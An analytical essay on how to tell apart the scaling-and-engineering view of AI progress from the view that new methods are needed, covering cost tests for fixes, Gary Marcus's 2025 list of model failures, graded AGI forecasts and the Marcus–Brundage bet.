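The size of the code is a poor guide to this. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant, which has over 500,000 lines. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of it is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs an action and the program carries it out. A permission system can take thousands of lines without containing any knowledge of the task.

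The cost test measures how much each successive halving of one failure's rate costs over several rounds of tuning. Reducing an 8% failure rate to 0.125% takes six halvings. If each costs the same, the total is six times the cost of the first. If each costs twice as much as the one before, the total is 63 times the first, and if each costs ten times as much, it is 111,111 times. The engineering view could still be plausible if the cost doubled each time, but hardly if it rose tenfold.

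Laboratories don't publish what particular fixes cost. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, relays a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, and argues that reliability may not improve fast enough to justify the money. But that total doesn't separate out the cost of each fix. Falling chip prices could also hide any increase in the difficulty of fixes, so any record should include computation as well as dollars.

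GPT-6 Astra illustrates the last test. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on automated business workflows, 69% to 60%, and on reasoning over professional documents, 31% to 27%. But on GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, it scored about 45 Elo points below Sol. By the standard formula, graders would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped too early rather than lost ability. If so, developers could fix this by changing how much effort the model puts in.

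These are still benchmarks, although they are closer to real jobs. Workplace data, such as OpenAI's records of its research agents, are closer still, but can also reflect delays unrelated to the model. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people couldn't review it fast enough. Both views are compatible with that result. To tell the views apart, the researchers would have to measure how much of the code needed correction and whether that share fell with newer models.

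### Marcus's list of failures, two years later

Marcus published his list of failures the day after Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The list had eight observations about the models of the time, and Marcus said none of the problems had a principled solution. The best way to find out which problems persist would be to repeat the original tests, with fresh variants, on the newest models. The verdicts below are less direct because they depend mostly on related results from 2026.

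| Complaint in January 2025 | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar problems and small variations break models | Much weaker in mathematics and puzzles, unsettled elsewhere |
| o1 loses 30% on altered Putnam problems | o1 is obsolete, and new theorems make the same weakness unlikely in the best models |
| Common-sense reasoning is unreliable | Persists in errands and in judging what users want |
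| o1's results may be fragile and hard to reproduce | Outdated for o1, but scores still depend on the harness |
| Gains come from heavy practice data in a few fields | Still a live worry, since laboratories don't disclose their data |
| OpenAI gave no clean test of o3 on unfamiliar problems | Partly answered by unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Pure scaling has reached diminishing returns | Plausible for 2023 to 2025, doubtful after OpenAI's results for 2026 |
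| Models invent facts and sources | Persists, at a rate that varies by task |

Mathematical work from 2026 supports the first two verdicts. Claude could hardly have found new steps towards the Riemann hypothesis if unfamiliar variable names caused it to make mistakes. But a model can be robust in mathematics, where it has had extensive training, and still fail when problems in another field are changed slightly.

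Language models still invent facts often enough that evaluators check for them. In its latest version of Harvey's legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The rule doesn't measure how often models invent facts, but it would be unnecessary if they had stopped.

Marcus was right to expect two or three of these failures to last, but he seems to have been wrong about how deep the mathematical failure was. He also wrote that long reasoning would have little commercial success if it proved unreliable outside fields with plentiful practice data. Reasoning has since become standard in the leading models, though it is still unclear whether his doubts about profits were justified.

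### Dated predictions

People who expect rapid progress have missed many deadlines. Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions every year, found in *2025 in AI predictions* that those about 2025 mostly overestimated what AI would do. The table combines her verdicts with those in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small independent site AI Forecast Ledger. It also includes predictions that are still open.

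| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk in 2024: AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Missed, according to both |
| Aidan McLau in 2024: 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | Missed, though newer models contributed to solutions in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei in March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Missed, according to both |
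| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei in January 2026: AI handles most software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months | Due by January 2027 |
| Greg Brockman in spring 2026: AGI within a couple of years | Open |

Some of these predictions missed only narrowly. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the head of Claude Code said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. This is a company's claim about itself, and the amount of code AI writes doesn't show who made the important decisions, but it suggests Amodei's prediction was closer than "missed" implies. His newer prediction will probably fail if he meant unsupervised work, since OpenAI's agents still finish only a quarter of some kinds of coding tasks on their own.

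AI Forecast Ledger counts only one success, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, among five settled forecasts. Five are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, since one success in a random sample of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The sample also isn't random, because the site picks the loudest predictions. Taylor describes a similar bias in her own collection, where the people who make striking near-term forecasts tend to be those who expect the most.

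More careful forecasters have missed in both directions. Observer reports that in February 2026 the *AI 2027* team put progress at about two thirds of the pace it had expected and moved its likely date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. A forecaster now at METR underestimated progress. She published predictions for 2026 in mid-January, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she already found her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Months later, she decided that her prediction that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal had also been wrong, although on reflection she found that case more ambiguous (Planned Obsolescence, *hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

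In 2023, Taylor predicted that by 2025 models might be able to write a 20-word sequence with exact numbers of doubled and tripled words, but would probably still fail at a similar task that people find easy. She now scores this prediction about instruction-following as false and says she underestimated progress. She may have conceded too soon, because models tested in 2026 still often missed exact word counts.

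People who expect a new method have also predicted advances that didn't arrive on time. One writer in Taylor's collection wrongly predicted in 2025 that, within six months, research on models that keep updating their weights would produce a small model about as good as GPT-4 with effectively no limit on its context.

A missed date is weaker evidence between the two views than people on either side assume. It mostly shows that somebody was wrong about speed, since known methods may be enough but slow. Two predictions in Taylor's collection are more useful because they concern the methods themselves. Richard Sutton doesn't expect large language models to be at the leading edge of AI for more than another decade. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expects no new trends by 2035 beyond language models, scaled pretraining, reasoning and the handling of more kinds of data, such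 as images. They can't both be right, but it will take until 2035 to find out who is.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet. According to Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

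1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by working with a non-expert.
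7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-quality, paradigm-shifting discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Convert proofs from ordinary mathematical writing into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At these odds, a bettor would need to be about 91% confident to take Brundage's side. But both have promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the result only decides who chooses the charity.

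A panel that both men accept will judge. It can count a task as done even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks would be enough to do so. The tasks can't require ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed. A later amendment limits the tenth task to proofs that build on existing formal libraries and requires success on 20 papers out of 20. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass this test only 36% of the time, but a perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

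Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged that he was right and that only the reading task was perhaps within reach. The Lean proofs of 2026 have since made the tenth task look achievable, although writing a new proof in Lean isn't quite the same as translating 20 existing papers. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging for the fourth task, but its grid games are far simpler than most video games. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly meet the ninth, because Alpöge contributed much more than the "little or no human involvement" the task allows.

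At the end of 2026, with a year to go, Brundage is therefore probably well short of the eight tasks he needs. AI can fail only two of the ten if he is to win, so it must manage at least one of the book, screenplay and discovery tasks even if it manages all the others. If each of those three had a 30% chance of success and each of the other seven a 95% chance, and the outcomes were independent, he would win about 52% of the time. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

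The result of the bet will be better evidence of whether AI is close to human ability than of how it got there. The terms don't restrict the methods, so Brundage could win through a method nobody has invented yet, and Marcus could win because judges disliked the screenplays.

### How each side can avoid losing

Marcus can count a success by today's systems as support for his own view. Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* calls Claude Code "plainly neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. In May, Marcus (2026) called the laboratories' use of harnesses "absolute vindication". Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists his predictions that in 2029 "pure LLMs" will still hallucinate and make stupid errors, while other architectures may do better. If every product with a harness is neurosymbolic, no product on the market could prove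 those predictions wrong.

Marcus has a reasonable claim to credit. Infobae notes that he proposed combining networks with symbols in March 2022, before harnesses became common, so he didn't invent the idea afterwards to account for their success. But it also distinguishes harnesses from the expert systems of the 1980s, which put a specialist's knowledge into rules. In a modern agent, the model supplies that knowledge, and the harness only manages permissions, tools and memory. The success of harnesses supports Marcus's view that models need software around them, but it doesn't show that written rules have to do the reasoning.

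A demand for a "principled" solution creates a similar problem, because anyone can dismiss a working fix as unprincipled. So does redefining intelligence each time a model passes a test. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse the other side of redefinition in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that people who say AGI has arrived have replaced its original meaning, flexible ability in a wide range of environments, with high scores on benchmarks. They have a point, especially about companies that define AGI by economic value.

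The critics' contrast between intelligence and "statistical approximation" is harder to test. If it describes what happens inside a model, nothing the model does could count against it. But critics also name robustness and transfer to new situations as marks of general intelligence, and experimenters can measure both. Critics should say in advance how much of either would satisfy them.

Supporters of the engineering view can also avoid being proven wrong, either by saying that nobody has seriously tried to fix a failure or by leaving AGI undefined. Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, leaves the term undefined in its prediction "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions more honestly than most, with two of last year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong, but nobody can grade this one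 without a definition of AGI.

The easiest way for the engineering side to avoid being proved wrong is to call every successful fix tuning. Amodei's 2017 hypothesis, as Infobae summarises it, was that new methods and cleverness matter little compared with compute, data and the length of training. This is a bold claim that could turn out to be false, but it becomes unfalsifiable if every later invention that works counts as a better way to use compute.

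Before the work starts, both sides could agree on a list of known methods, which might include pretraining, the usual kinds of post-training, long reasoning, retrieval, notes and tools. They would then choose a failure to fix, a deadline and a test, such as no more than three violations across 3,000 new requests with unpublished kinds of constraint. If developers passed using only listed methods, the result would support the engineering view for that failure. If they needed another method, the result would support the new-method view, even if everyone called that method routine a year later.

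Outsiders would struggle to enforce such an agreement because they can't see how a laboratory trained its model. This may be changing a little, since OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*. If these evaluators had access to training records, they could check the developer's methods against the list.
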